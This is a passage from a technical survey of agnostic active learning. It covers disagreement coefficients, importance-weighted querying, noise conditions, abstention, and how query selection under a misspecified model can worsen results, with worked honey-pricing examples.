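The savings depend on how much disagreement is left once only good hypotheses survive. Theorists measure this with the *disagreement coefficient*, κ. Let h* be the best hypothesis and B(h*, r) the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a share r of the cases. Let DIS be the region where any two members of that set disagree, and P the share of cases in that region. Then, as in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026),

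κ = the largest value, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

For a threshold, κ = 2. Suppose prices are spread evenly from $0 to $16, to the cent, and the best limit is $11. The limits that differ from it on at most r = 5% of prices run from $10.20 to $11.80. At every price in between, some two of these limits disagree. These prices are 10% of the total, so the ratio of that share to r is 2. Halving r halves the share, so the ratio stays at 2.

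Other classes have much larger coefficients. Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 jars. For each jar, there is a hypothesis that a customer likes only that one, and there is one more hypothesis that she likes none. If she likes none, each of the other hypotheses is wrong about a single jar, or 0.1% of cases, but together they disagree about every jar. The coefficient is 1,000, and each "no" rules out just one hypothesis. Decision trees fall between these extremes, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on their coefficient.

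To see how κ affects the number of answers, suppose the learner has discarded every hypothesis whose error is more than γ above the best. A remaining hypothesis can differ from h* only on cases where one of the two contradicts the respondent, so they differ on at most a fraction 2ν + γ of cases. The region therefore covers at most a fraction κ(2ν + γ). If ν = 0, the region keeps shrinking as γ does, and the number of answers the learner needs grows only with log(1/ε). For thresholds, this is the exponential gain over passive learning that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls the canonical example.

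If ν is above zero, the region is only guaranteed to shrink to about 2κν. To detect an overall difference of ε, the learner must detect a difference of ε/(2κν) within the region, and the number of answers it needs grows with the inverse square of that difference, as κ²ν²/ε². A later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007) reduced the factor κ² to κ. *Activized Learning* (2011) also credits it with setting a new standard of simplicity.

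### Weighting answers by how likely they were to be asked

A² needs a list of surviving hypotheses, which is impractical for a large class. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2010) avoid the list in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. As each case arrives, their learner chooses a probability p, queries the case with that probability, and weights any answer it receives by 1/p.

The weights cancel the effect of the selection on average. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive. The learner asks about 100 of them for certain and about each of the other 900 with probability 0.1, for roughly 190 answers. If a rule is wrong on 45 of the 900, the learner will see about 4.5 of those mistakes on average, and each one counts ten times, so the expected total is 45. The estimate is noisy, though, with a standard deviation of about 20. Smaller probabilities reduce the number of answers needed but increase the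 weight on each one.

To set p, the learner fits the best rule to the weighted answers so far, then the best rule that makes the opposite prediction on the new case. Any program that can fit a rule to weighted examples can do both fits. If the two rules have similar errors, p is 1 and the learner always asks. If the second is clearly worse, p is small but never zero, so the learner never permanently stops asking about part of the pool, unlike binary search, which does so after the no at $9.

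The weighted answers also give unbiased error estimates for hypotheses outside the class that the learner searched. For example, a designer who later suspects that customers distrust cheap honey can use the same data to test a rule with both a lower and an upper price limit.

The guarantees depend on a constant that controls how cautious the learner is. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, note that it is hard to set before seeing a lot of data. They also criticize the usual practice of sampling uniformly from the region of disagreement, since some cases there are far more useful than others. Their method uses experimental design to find the most useful ones.

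### What no learner can avoid

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that an active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² answers in the worst case. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) raised this lower bound to dν²/ε², where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers (d = 1 for price limits). Passive learning needs on the order of dν/ε² + d/ε answers, and *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that attains the optimal rate for every ν. If ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the leading terms, ignoring constants and d, are 100 answers for active learning and 1,000 for passive.

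A small example shows where both numbers come from. On a fifth of the cases, the chance that the respondent says yes is either 52.5% or 47.5%, and the learner doesn't know which. One hypothesis predicts yes on all these cases and the other predicts no. Both are always right on the other four-fifths. The better hypothesis has an error of 9.5%, and the other is worse by one percentage point. To choose correctly 95% of the time, the learner needs about 1,080 answers from the uncertain fifth. An active learner can ask all its questions there, but a passive learner needs about 5,400 answers in total because only one in five of its cases falls there.

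Active learning thus saves answers by skipping cases that are already settled, but it cannot make the coin tosses more informative. If ν stays fixed while ε shrinks, both requirements grow as 1/ε², so the exponential advantage disappears and only a constant factor remains.

This difficulty can arise even when the answers aren't random. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study respondents who always give the same answer to the same question but follow a rule outside the class. Their hard example replaces the repeated coin toss with a great many rare cases, each with a fixed answer, and a slight majority of the answers are either yes or no. A passive learner can memorize the cases it has seen, but that helps it little in predicting the rest.

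Memorizing does help when any two hypotheses differ on at most K cases. The number of examples a passive learner needs then grows as K^(1/3)/ε rather than 1/ε², ignoring d and logarithmic factors. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

### Milder assumptions about the answers

The agnostic guarantee overstates how many answers are needed when errors are only careless slips. If a customer has a true limit but answers wrongly 10% of the time, then ν = 0.1, and the worst-case figure for ε = 0.001 is on the order of 10,000 answers. Reweighting finds her limit among 1,000 possible limits in about 37 answers. Two common assumptions fall between the agnostic case and careless slips, but both require the best rule to be in the class, so neither covers the customer who refuses the $9 jar.

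*Massart noise* means that on every case the chance of a wrong answer is at most some β below one half. Nowak's noisy search relies on the same kind of limit. *Tsybakov noise* also allows cases where the answer is nearly a coin toss, as long as they are rare. Write η(x) for the chance of a yes on case x. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, state the condition as

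P( |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ constant × t^(α/(1−α)), for every t > 0

where α lies between 0 and 1, and larger values mean fewer near-tosses. They also settle a question that had been open for 20 years by proving that passive learning needs on the order of d/ε^(2−α) examples, with no extra logarithmic factor.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition if the differences in utility between paired jars in the pool are spread smoothly around zero. When two jars have nearly equal utility, the chance of choosing the first differs from one half by about a quarter of the difference in utility. The share of pairs for which this chance is within t of one half is therefore proportional to t, which gives α = 1/2. Passive learning then needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 answers.

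*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that for α up to 1/2, active learning needs on the order of 1/ε^(2−2α) answers, which is 1/ε at α = 1/2. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 answers, compared with 1,000 for passive learning. At ε = 0.001, it is 1,000 compared with about 32,000, again leaving out constants, dimension and logarithms. Hanneke and Yang also prove that under Tsybakov noise, active learning always needs fewer answers than passive learning once ε is small enough.

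Under Massart noise, or with no errors at all, the gain depends on the hypothesis class. Hanneke and Yang measure this with the *star number*, s. It is the size of the largest set of cases where one hypothesis can be paired, for each case, with another that disagrees with it on that case and no other in the set. For price limits in whole dollars, s = 2, because a limit of $11 differs from a limit of $10 only at $11 and from a limit of $12 only at $12, and no third price can be added to the set. For the customer who likes at most one of 1,000 jars, s = 1,000. Even a utility function that adds up points for price, sweetness and origin has an unlimited star number if the features can take any values.

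The disagreement coefficient depends on how the cases are distributed, and its largest value over all distributions is the smaller of the star number s and 1/ε. With error-free answers, active learning clearly improves on passive learning in the worst case when s is much smaller than d/ε. Massart noise lowers that threshold to (1 − 2β)d/ε. For the 1,000 jars, d = 1, so a gain would require ε to be far below 0.1%, which is less than one jar.

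An unlimited star number rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but real pools may be easier than the worst case. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space, the disagreement coefficient for linear utilities grows only with the square root of the number of features.

Richer questions can also help. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* (2024) lets the learner ask whether a statistic computed over many answers exceeds a cutoff. For linear rules under Massart noise, its polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of at most the noise rate plus ε, and the number of such questions grows only as a power of log(1/ε). With arbitrary errors, the learner still needs at least on the order of 1/ε of these questions, even for a class as simple as the 1,000 jars.

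### Letting the learner abstain

In the coin-toss example, the learner needs over a thousand answers to decide between two predictions that are almost equally bad. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the two chances to 50.25% and 49.75% and raises the number of answers needed to about 108,000. A learner allowed to leave such cases undecided can avoid nearly all this work.

In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) count each abstention as slightly less than half an error. If an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, abstaining on the uncertain fifth in the harder version is better than making even the better prediction, whose error there is 0.4975. The learner therefore doesn't have to find out which answer is slightly more likely. For a fixed abstention penalty, this approach needs exponentially fewer answers than passive learning or active learning that must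 always predict.

The algorithm abstains only where the answers really are close to a coin toss, so it doesn't abstain on cases that are merely unfamiliar or use up its queries on questions with no clear answer. Zhu and Nowak also extend the method to some forms of misspecification.

The guarantee doesn't contradict Kääriäinen's bound, because it penalizes an undecided case less than a guess. Whether that is reasonable depends on the application. A shop can put two jars side by side when it can't tell which one a customer prefers, but some systems must choose a single answer.

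### Competing with the best plan for a particular pool

A bound based on the disagreement coefficient can be far higher than the number of queries a particular pool requires. Price and Zhou instead compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same hypotheses and the same distribution of cases. If any algorithm can reach an error of order η with m* queries, theirs does so with O(m* log N) queries, where N is the number of hypotheses (log₂ N is about 20 for a million hypotheses).

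The guarantee is weaker than ν + ε in one respect, because it only bounds the error to within a constant factor of η. If ν is 10%, the error could be 20% or 30%, depending on the constant. This is good enough when some hypothesis fits almost perfectly, but not when people's answers are often inconsistent.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it has to handle the hypotheses one by one. A faster search could not generally remove the factor of log N. Price and Zhou's NP-hardness result for error-free answers also applies to the agnostic problem, which includes the error-free problem as a special case.

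*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a related guarantee for answers that follow the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Its algorithm uses a number of queries that is at most polynomial in the best possible number, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires the right hypothesis to be in the class, so it covers noisy choices but not cases where the assumed form of the utility is wrong.

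### A gain for every class

For almost 20 years, general bounds on agnostic active learning had a leading term similar to κdν²/ε². This improves on the dν/ε² for passive learning only if κ is below 1/ν. At ν = 0.1, a threshold with κ = 2 gains a factor of five, while a class with κ = 10 gains nothing. Nobody knew whether the factor of κ was unavoidable or came from a weakness in the algorithms.

Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the factor is unnecessary. A new algorithm achieves a leading term of order dν²/ε² for every class, which matches the lower bound. This is smaller than the leading term for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, whatever the disagreement coefficient or star number.

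The key idea is to isolate the cases that make hypotheses hard to compare. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a similar strategy for Tsybakov noise. Their algorithm looks for two nearly best hypotheses that disagree on many cases, and moves those cases into a separate region. Exactly one of the two hypotheses is wrong on each of these cases, so the cases can make up little more than 2ν of the pool, and each hypothesis is wrong on about half of them. The uncertain fifth in the coin-toss example is a region of this kind. Outside the region, the remaining hypotheses differ on few cases, so the learner can compare them accurately with few answers, and an active learner can concentrate its questions inside the region.

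When ν = 0, the leading term is zero, but a learner still needs about 1,000 questions to find out whether a customer likes one of 1,000 jars. Hanneke and Yang's lower bounds for error-free answers imply that any guarantee that holds for every distribution must also include a term at least on the order of s or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. The table compares these terms for ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, d and logarithms.

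| Best-in-class error ν | Passive, leading term (ν/ε²) | Active, leading term (ν²/ε²) | Minimum further term for a class with a large star number (1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The leading term improves most when ν is small, but the further term dominates there. When ν is large, the leading term dominates and improves only modestly. If ν were as high as the human error rates of 12% to 37% that *Crowd-PrefRL* cites, the leading term would shrink by a factor of roughly three to eight, ignoring constants, which could matter a great deal at that scale.

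The theorem bounds the number of answers needed, not the computing time. A program can compare every pair in a short list of hypotheses, but searching richer classes becomes a problem. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) cites a proof that finding a linear rule with error ν + ε is computationally hard even for a learner that can choose its queries. Hanneke's result is therefore best read as a bound on how many answers are enough in principle, not as a practical method for learning linear utilities.

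*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* gives an efficient algorithm for a looser target, an error of ε plus a constant multiple of ν, when the cases follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/p or 1/ε queries, whichever is smaller, to find examples of the rarer answer, where p is that answer's share of the cases. It also needs additional queries in proportion to the number of features. But the learner must be able to compose its own cases, and doing so produced unrecognizable characters in Baum and Lang's experiment.

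### When the answers are not the preferences

All these theorems define error as disagreement with the respondent's answers, so a systematic mistake, such as a bias toward longer texts, counts as correct. Suppose that in 20% of pairs, raters choose the longer text although the shorter one is better by their own standards. If the class contains a rule that matches all their answers, including these mistakes, then ν = 0. An agnostic learner will find a rule that agrees with at least 99% of the answers, and that rule will be wrong about roughly 20% of the pairs.

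For any rule h, a simple inequality separates the two problems:

P(h differs from the true preference) ≤ P(h differs from the answer) + P(the answer differs from the true preference)

More answers can bring the first term on the right down to about ν, but they do nothing to the second.

A richer hypothesis class can move the learned rule further from what the raters really prefer. Hypotheses that cannot take length into account may fail to reproduce the raters' habit. The best-in-class error ν is then higher and the guarantee looks weaker, but the resulting rule could be closer to the raters' real preferences. Adding length lowers ν and lets the learner copy the mistake more exactly. A low ν is therefore good evidence that the class can imitate the respondent, but only weak evidence that it has captured the respondent's preferences.

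A learner that abstains can similarly miss consistent preferences. If half the customers always choose jar A and the other half always choose jar B, the learner will leave the pair undecided. It could avoid this by treating the customer's identity as part of the case, but it would then need answers from each customer or some way to group them.

The guarantees also hold only for the distribution that defines the error. A rule with an excess error of 1% may make mistakes scattered across the whole pool, or it may be wrong on every case of a kind that makes up 1% of the pool. The theorem allows both, but if that kind later makes up half of the cases the system is used on, a rule that always gets it wrong will be wrong at least half the time.

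## How choosing the questions shifts the data

An active learner causes a covariate shift by choosing its own queries. If none of the hypotheses it can choose from fits the truth, this shift can cause it to learn a worse rule than it would have from random queries, and collecting more answers won't fix this.

### A straight line and a curve

Suppose jars of honey differ only in sweetness x, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a customer's utility for a jar is x². Her rating of each jar is her utility plus random noise. The learner assumes utility is a straight line in x.

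If that were true, the learner should ask only about the least sweet and the sweetest jar, because points far apart determine a line most precisely. With n ratings and noise variance σ², noise adds about 4σ²/(3n) to the mean squared error when half the ratings come from each end, and about 2σ²/n when they come from evenly spread jars. Asking only about the two end jars therefore takes a third fewer ratings to reach the same error from noise.

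But the customer's utility is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the endpoint ratings lead to the line y = x. For the jar in the middle, this line predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.25. Over all jars, its mean squared error is

∫₀¹ (x − x²)² dx = 1/30

The best line is x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, one-sixth as much. Evenly spread ratings lead to that line. The table adds the error from noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the range of her utilities.

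| Ratings | Error, endpoints only | Error, evenly spread jars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.206 |
| 24 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| No limit | 0.033 | 0.006 |

Asking at the endpoints is better up to about 24 ratings and worse after that. With half as much noise, the advantage disappears after six ratings.

The learner gets no warning, because a line through two points always fits them. Nor can the ratings steer it toward the middle. For a line with normally distributed noise, the expected information gain is

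EIG(x) = ½ log₂( 1 + v(x)/σ² )

where v(x) is the learner's remaining uncertainty about the height of the line at x. This uncertainty depends on which jars the learner has asked about but not on how the customer rated them. As Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, point out, the learner could write down all its questions before hearing a single answer.

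With a correct model, a more informative experiment is never worse. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that this fails when the model is wrong, and that the highest-scoring designs can then lead to confident but wrong conclusions. For example, a thousand endpoint ratings make the learner nearly certain of y = x. The problem can grow when a learner composes complicated queries instead of picking jars from a shelf. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFBED*, found that optimizing such queries exploits flaws in the learner's model of the answers, much as a system trained against a reward model exploits flaws in the reward.

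In this example, the choice of line affects predicted ratings but not predicted comparisons. The lines x and x − 1/6 differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choice between any two jars. If utility were x³, the endpoint line would have a slope of 1 and the best line a slope of 0.9. Both would still rank the jars correctly by sweetness, but if price also mattered, the endpoint line's slope would give the wrong trade-off between sweetness and price.

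### From regression to preferences

Box and Draper showed in 1959 that designs chosen for a simple regression model give biased estimates when the model is too simple. MacKay noted in 1992 that active learning produces an unrepresentative sample but dismissed the concern on Bayesian grounds. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, object that his argument assumes a correct model. Sugiyama (2005) and Bach (2006) had already studied active learning for misspecified models. Bach's work covers generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model to choices.

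Sloman and colleagues asked whether learners that maximize expected information gain have the same bias. In their main simulation, the truth was a quadratic curve with noise, and the learner fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each. With the quadratic and the cubic, which can both match the truth, active learning reduced the error faster than random queries and ended with the same error. With the line, active learning ended with a higher error than random queries.

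The harm also grew with the distance between the truth and the best available line, because the same unrepresentative sample does more damage when the model is further off. The questions didn't get worse, since a learner that fits a line selects the same ones whatever the truth is.

The team then set the learner's assumed noise to ten times the true level, and the gap between active and random queries disappeared. To find out why, they kept the old queries and changed only the assumed noise. The gap still closed, so the improvement came from vaguer predictions, not from better questions. Part of the improvement is built into the error measure, which penalizes a miss in proportion to its square divided by the assumed noise variance. Assuming ten times the noise therefore makes the same miss count a hundredth as much. The learner's predictions become less certain, which is useful when the fitted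 line is wrong, but the line may be as wrong as before.

The team's last simulation concerned preferences. Simulated people chose between a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10, and getting nothing for certain. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which a person weighs each outcome by its probability. It had one unknown, α, which sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value:

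value of the gamble = p × gain^α − (1 − p) × loss^α

When the simulated people followed this formula, active learning found α faster than random questioning did, and both methods reached the same error. The simulated people were then made to follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. In that theory, people can misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more than gains, here up to twice as much. No value of α could reproduce their choices. Over 100 questions, active learning predicted their choices among the 200 available gambles less well than random questioning did. Assuming noisier choices again reduced the harm.

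All these results come from simulations, and the harm was less closely linked to the degree of misspecification for gambles than for lines. Still, a learner built on one standard theory of choice did worse than the random baseline because its respondents followed another.

### Three parts of the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the damage into parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the hypothesis that comes closest to it on the cases of later use, and f̂ for the rule the learner ends up with. Averaged over the cases of later use,

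E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term, E[(f̄ − f*)²], is the *misspecification bias*, which no data can reduce. The second term, E[(f̂ − f̄)²], is the *estimation bias*, the distance between the learned rule and the best one. For the honey ratings, these terms are 1/180 and 1/36, which add up to 1/30.

The remaining product, which the paper calls *error (de-)amplification*, is zero in that example, as it is whenever both the class and the learned rule are straight lines, because the best line's errors multiplied by any other line average to zero. In nonlinear models, the product can be positive, which means that f̂ differs from f̄ in the same direction as f̄ differs from the truth, so the two errors add up. If it is negative, they partly cancel, but the error of a rule from the class can never fall below the misspecification bias, since f̄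 is already the best rule in the class.

None of these terms can be computed without knowing the truth, so the paper also proves an upper bound. Call the product  when the average runs over the training cases instead. If  is zero or positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ C∞ × ( B∞² + 128 y∞² ln(|F|/δ) / (3n) − √3 Â )

B∞ is the largest gap between f̄ and the truth, y∞ the largest possible size of an answer, |F| the number of hypotheses and n the number of answers. C∞ is the *density ratio*, the largest factor by which any case is more common in later use than in training. If the learner asks about some kind of jar a tenth as often as the shop sells it, C∞ is at least 10.

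Shift and misspecification do much more harm together than apart because the density ratio multiplies B∞², which doesn't shrink as answers come in. Amortila and colleagues named this effect *misspecification amplification* in 2024. If a hypothesis fits perfectly, B∞ is zero and enough answers can make up for any finite ratio. For a learner that asks only at the endpoints, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

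The amplification term has opposite signs in the two formulas. A positive value raises the error in the decomposition but lowers the upper limit on the error in the bound. Tang and colleagues explain that a positive product marks cases where the learned rule is wrong in the same direction as the best rule, so asking about those cases and correcting the rule does the most good. That is a sensible reason for choosing a question, but the bound doesn't establish it, because the minus sign lowers a limit on the error rather than the error itself. The decomposition holds for any distribution, so a positive value adds to the learned rule's error on the training cases too.

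The bound is also very loose for small budgets. With 1,000 hypotheses, answers between −1 and 1, 30 queries and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is about 14, while a squared error can't exceed 4. The proof assumes training cases are drawn from a fixed distribution, but an active learner's cases aren't drawn that way. The bound is better read as motivation for the paper's method than as a guarantee.

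### Scoring questions on three counts

The method, R-IDeA, multiplies three numbers for each possible query x:

R-IDeA(x) = EIG(x) × ( 1 − λ · MMD(with x) / MMD(without x) ) × S( (|f̂(x) − g(x)| − τ) / κ )

*EIG(x)* is the ordinary expected information gain.

The middle factor is higher for more representative queries. *MMD*, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two samples are, here the queries so far and a sample of later cases. At λ = 1, a query x that reduces the discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.4 gets a factor of 0.2, and one that leaves it unchanged gets zero. At λ = 0.25, the same queries get 0.8 and 0.75, so representativeness hardly affects the choice.

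The last factor is meant to pick out de-amplifying queries. Because f̄ is unknown, the learner trains a substitute, g, to fit the answers so far while differing from f̂ by at least τ wherever possible. S is the logistic curve, and κ sets how sharply the factor rises once g and f̂ differ by more than τ.

Tang and colleagues try to prove that a large enough gap between f̂ and f̄ guarantees a positive product, but they overlook signs. Suppose the best rule is never off by more than 1. In a case where the truth is 0, it could predict −1 while the learned rule predicts 10. The gap is then 11, far above the paper's threshold, but the product is −11. In practice, the factor favors cases where two models disagree even though both fit the answers. This is an old and reasonable idea, closely related to the region of disagreement in agnostic active learning, and it may explain much of the method's success.

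The paper tests R-IDeA against random queries, expected information gain alone, and a version called R-I that leaves out the last factor.

- *Polynomial regression.* The truth was 1 + 2x − 0.5x² with noise, and the learner fitted a line to 10 answers. R-I beat both random queries and information gain alone, and R-IDeA did best. Replacing g with the true f̄ made little difference.
- *Source localization.* The learner measured signal strength at 30 chosen points to locate two hidden sources, with wrong values for the background level and the strength of the sources. R-IDeA had the lowest error. For R-I and information gain alone, the error crept upward during the experiment even as their queries became more representative.
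- *Pharmacokinetics.* The learner chose 10 times over 24 hours at which to take blood samples and measure a drug. It assumed that the body absorbs the drug along two routes when there was only one. R-IDeA again had the lowest error.

In source localization and pharmacokinetics, R-IDeA also had the *largest* shift of all the methods, so a representative sample can't be the full explanation. The curve x² is an extreme example. It crosses the best line at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, so a learner that asks about only those two jars gets the line exactly, although its sample is as unrepresentative as one from the endpoints. The same two points work for any quadratic curve on this range, so a shop could use them without knowing how strongly the customer's utility bends, as long as it knew the curve was quadratic.

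R-IDeA's performance depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1 it did worse than random queries in source localization, and at λ = 0.25 it did worse than random queries in pharmacokinetics and in a harder version of the regression task. A user who doesn't know how the model is wrong can't tell which value to use, and Tang and colleagues leave an automatic choice to later work. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) tried R-IDeA on a pharmacokinetic task with outliers and wrongly specified noise. Its error was so much higher than that of the other methods that they left it off the graph. Two of the three also worked on R-IDeA, so bias against the method probably doesn't explain the result.

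### When correcting the selection helps

Weighting each answer by one over the probability of asking for it undoes the selection when cases arrive one at a time. In a fixed pool, that isn't enough, because each case leaves the pool once the learner has asked about it. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights for this situation. If the pool has N cases, the learner will ask M questions, and it picked its m-th case with probability q, the weight is

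v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 )

Under random selection, every weight is 1. Suppose instead that the learner chooses 100 questions from a pool of 1,000. The first question it picks gets a weight of 0.19 if the learner was ten times as likely to pick it as random selection would have been, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely.

These weights make the measured error unbiased for any rule fixed in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a line to curved data, the weights also gave a better line, close to the one they would have got with answers for the whole pool. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias and also made the error estimate less noisy, but the network was slightly worse than one trained without them.

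This happened because two biases were canceling each other. A flexible model fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training error is too low. An active learner picks hard cases, which raises the training error. For the digit network, the two effects were similar in size, so removing the selection bias left the bias from overfitting uncorrected. A straight line hardly overfits, so removing the selection bias only helped. On a dataset of clothing images, overfitting had a much larger effect than selection, and correcting the selection bias did not help there either.

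Weighting is therefore most useful for simple models, which have to compromise between regions they can't fit at once. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend it for measuring the error of a finished model, where overfitting no longer interferes. It matters less when the pool differs from the data the model will be used on, because that shift can easily be larger than the one caused by selection.

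Weights have a drawback even for simple models. Suppose that half of the honey ratings come from the endpoints and half from evenly spread jars. Without weights, the learner gets the line x − 1/12 and an error of 1/80, already much lower than 1/30. With weights, it approaches the best line, but only by giving the endpoint ratings almost no influence, so half of the ratings it collected are nearly unused.

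Weighting can't correct for jars that the learner never asks about. If all the ratings come from the two endpoints, the line y = x passes through both averages and remains the best fit whatever the weights. More generally, the corrected estimate leaves out exactly the error on the cases that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a random case some fixed share of the time, or using the scores as selection probabilities instead of always taking the highest. Either change gives every case some chance of selection, so weighting can correct for the uneven selection.

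### Aiming at the cases of later use

Expected information gain counts everything a learner could find out about the right hypothesis, including details that will never matter. *Expected predictive information gain* counts only what an answer reveals about the answers to later cases:

EPIG(x) = E_x*[ H(y* | x*) − E_y[ H(y* | x*, x, y) ] ]

Here x* is a case drawn from later use and y* is its answer. If the shop will only ever charge $14, asking the customer with 16 equally likely price limits about $9 gives 1 bit about her limit, but only 0.22 bits about whether she would pay $14. Asking about $14 gives 0.70 bits about her limit, and the shop can use all of that information.

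This saves questions, but it doesn't repair a wrong model. In the sweetness example, the endpoint questions minimize both the uncertainty about the line and the average uncertainty of its predictions over all the jars on sale. A learner that knows exactly which jars it will face still asks about the same two jars and ends with the same error, because it assumes the line is correct. The representativeness factor in R-IDeA instead compares the queries with the later cases without using the learner's model.

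Criteria like these need a sample of later cases. Without one, a cautious learner can spread its questions evenly. If a shop sells ten kinds of jar and the learner asks about each equally often, the density ratio can't exceed 10, whatever mix of them the shop sells later. Any other split allows a higher ratio.

Asking some questions at the endpoints can be safer than spreading them all evenly. The line x is off by up to 1/4, at the middle jar, and the line x − 1/6 by up to 1/6, at the two ends. The line with the smallest worst error is x − 1/8, which is never off by more than 1/8. A learner gets that line when three-quarters of its ratings come from evenly spread jars and a quarter from the endpoints. Again, the right mixture depends on the shape of the curve.

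### Designing for a model that may be wrong

Several recent methods use acquisition functions that account for the possibility that the model is wrong. An early example, *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022), protects the score against a wrong prior by looking for the least favorable prior near the stated one. Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth addressed the broader problem of wrong models in a 2025 workshop paper.

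Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice of questions as a game against an opponent. The learner chooses how to ask, and the opponent then changes how hypotheses and answers relate, within a fixed budget, to make the answers as uninformative as possible. An unlimited budget would let the opponent make every answer worthless. For a limited one, the paper derives both a score for choosing questions and a rule for learning from them:

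new weight ∝ old weight × (probability of the answer)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the opponent has a larger budget. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary reweighting. After a no to $9 with an assumed error rate of 10%, α = ½ leaves a 25% chance that the limit is $9 or more, compared with 10% at α = 1. A smaller α means that more evidence is needed to rule anything out, so early mistakes do less damage.

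Barlas and colleagues replace the probability of the answer with a loss function that the designer chooses, and use it both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. One of their losses gives little weight to answers far from what the learner expects. They tested the approach on four problems, including inferring a person's tastes from 10 choices between baskets of goods. The approach tended to beat ordinary expected information gain when outliers contaminated the answers. The outlier loss doesn't work for choices, so for the baskets they used an exponent of 0.6, as in the formula above, and got low errors with and without misspecification.

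In the pharmacokinetic task, the cautious method learned more slowly than the ordinary approach when the model was right. Barlas and colleagues set the exponent (or learning rate) separately for each problem, at 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and say that the field lacks a good way to choose it before any data arrive. Abdulsamad and colleagues' method also requires the user to decide how far to trust the model before asking any questions.

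These methods suit some kinds of misspecification better than others. For the customer whose utility is x², an exponent below 1 has the same effect as assuming noisier ratings. If the learner asks only at the endpoints, it still settles on y = x, but more slowly. A loss that discounts surprising answers could make things worse, because a learner that expects a rating of 0.5 for the middle jar would discount a rating of 0.25, which is the most useful answer it could get.

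Other designers choose questions to improve the decision that will be based on the answers. For example, a shop that only has to decide whether to stock sweet honey may not need to know the shape of the curve. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* reports that ordinary decision-focused methods can quickly lead to confidence in a choice that small unexpected effects would overturn. It proposes a criterion for selecting questions that lead to a stable choice.

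A more direct remedy, by Overstall and McGree (2022), uses two models, a simple one for learning and a richer one for predicting the answers. If the shop allows for a quadratic curve when it chooses questions, it will ask about the middle jar and the two end jars. With a third of the ratings from each jar, the fitted line has an error of 1/80 instead of 1/30, and the middle jar's ratings show that a line doesn't fit.

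*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, calls such approaches a partial solution at best, because the designer has to be able to write down a better model. It also notes that nobody yet knows how to set the opponent's budget or relate it to what a designer knows about the model's faults.

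## Benchmark experiments with wrong labels and shifted data

The proofs and small simulations don't show how well active learning works when a neural network selects which of thousands of photographs or news stories to have labeled. Researchers study this with labeled datasets. They hide the labels, reveal the label of each case the network selects, and measure its accuracy on separate test cases.

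### Gains that depend on tuning and on the model

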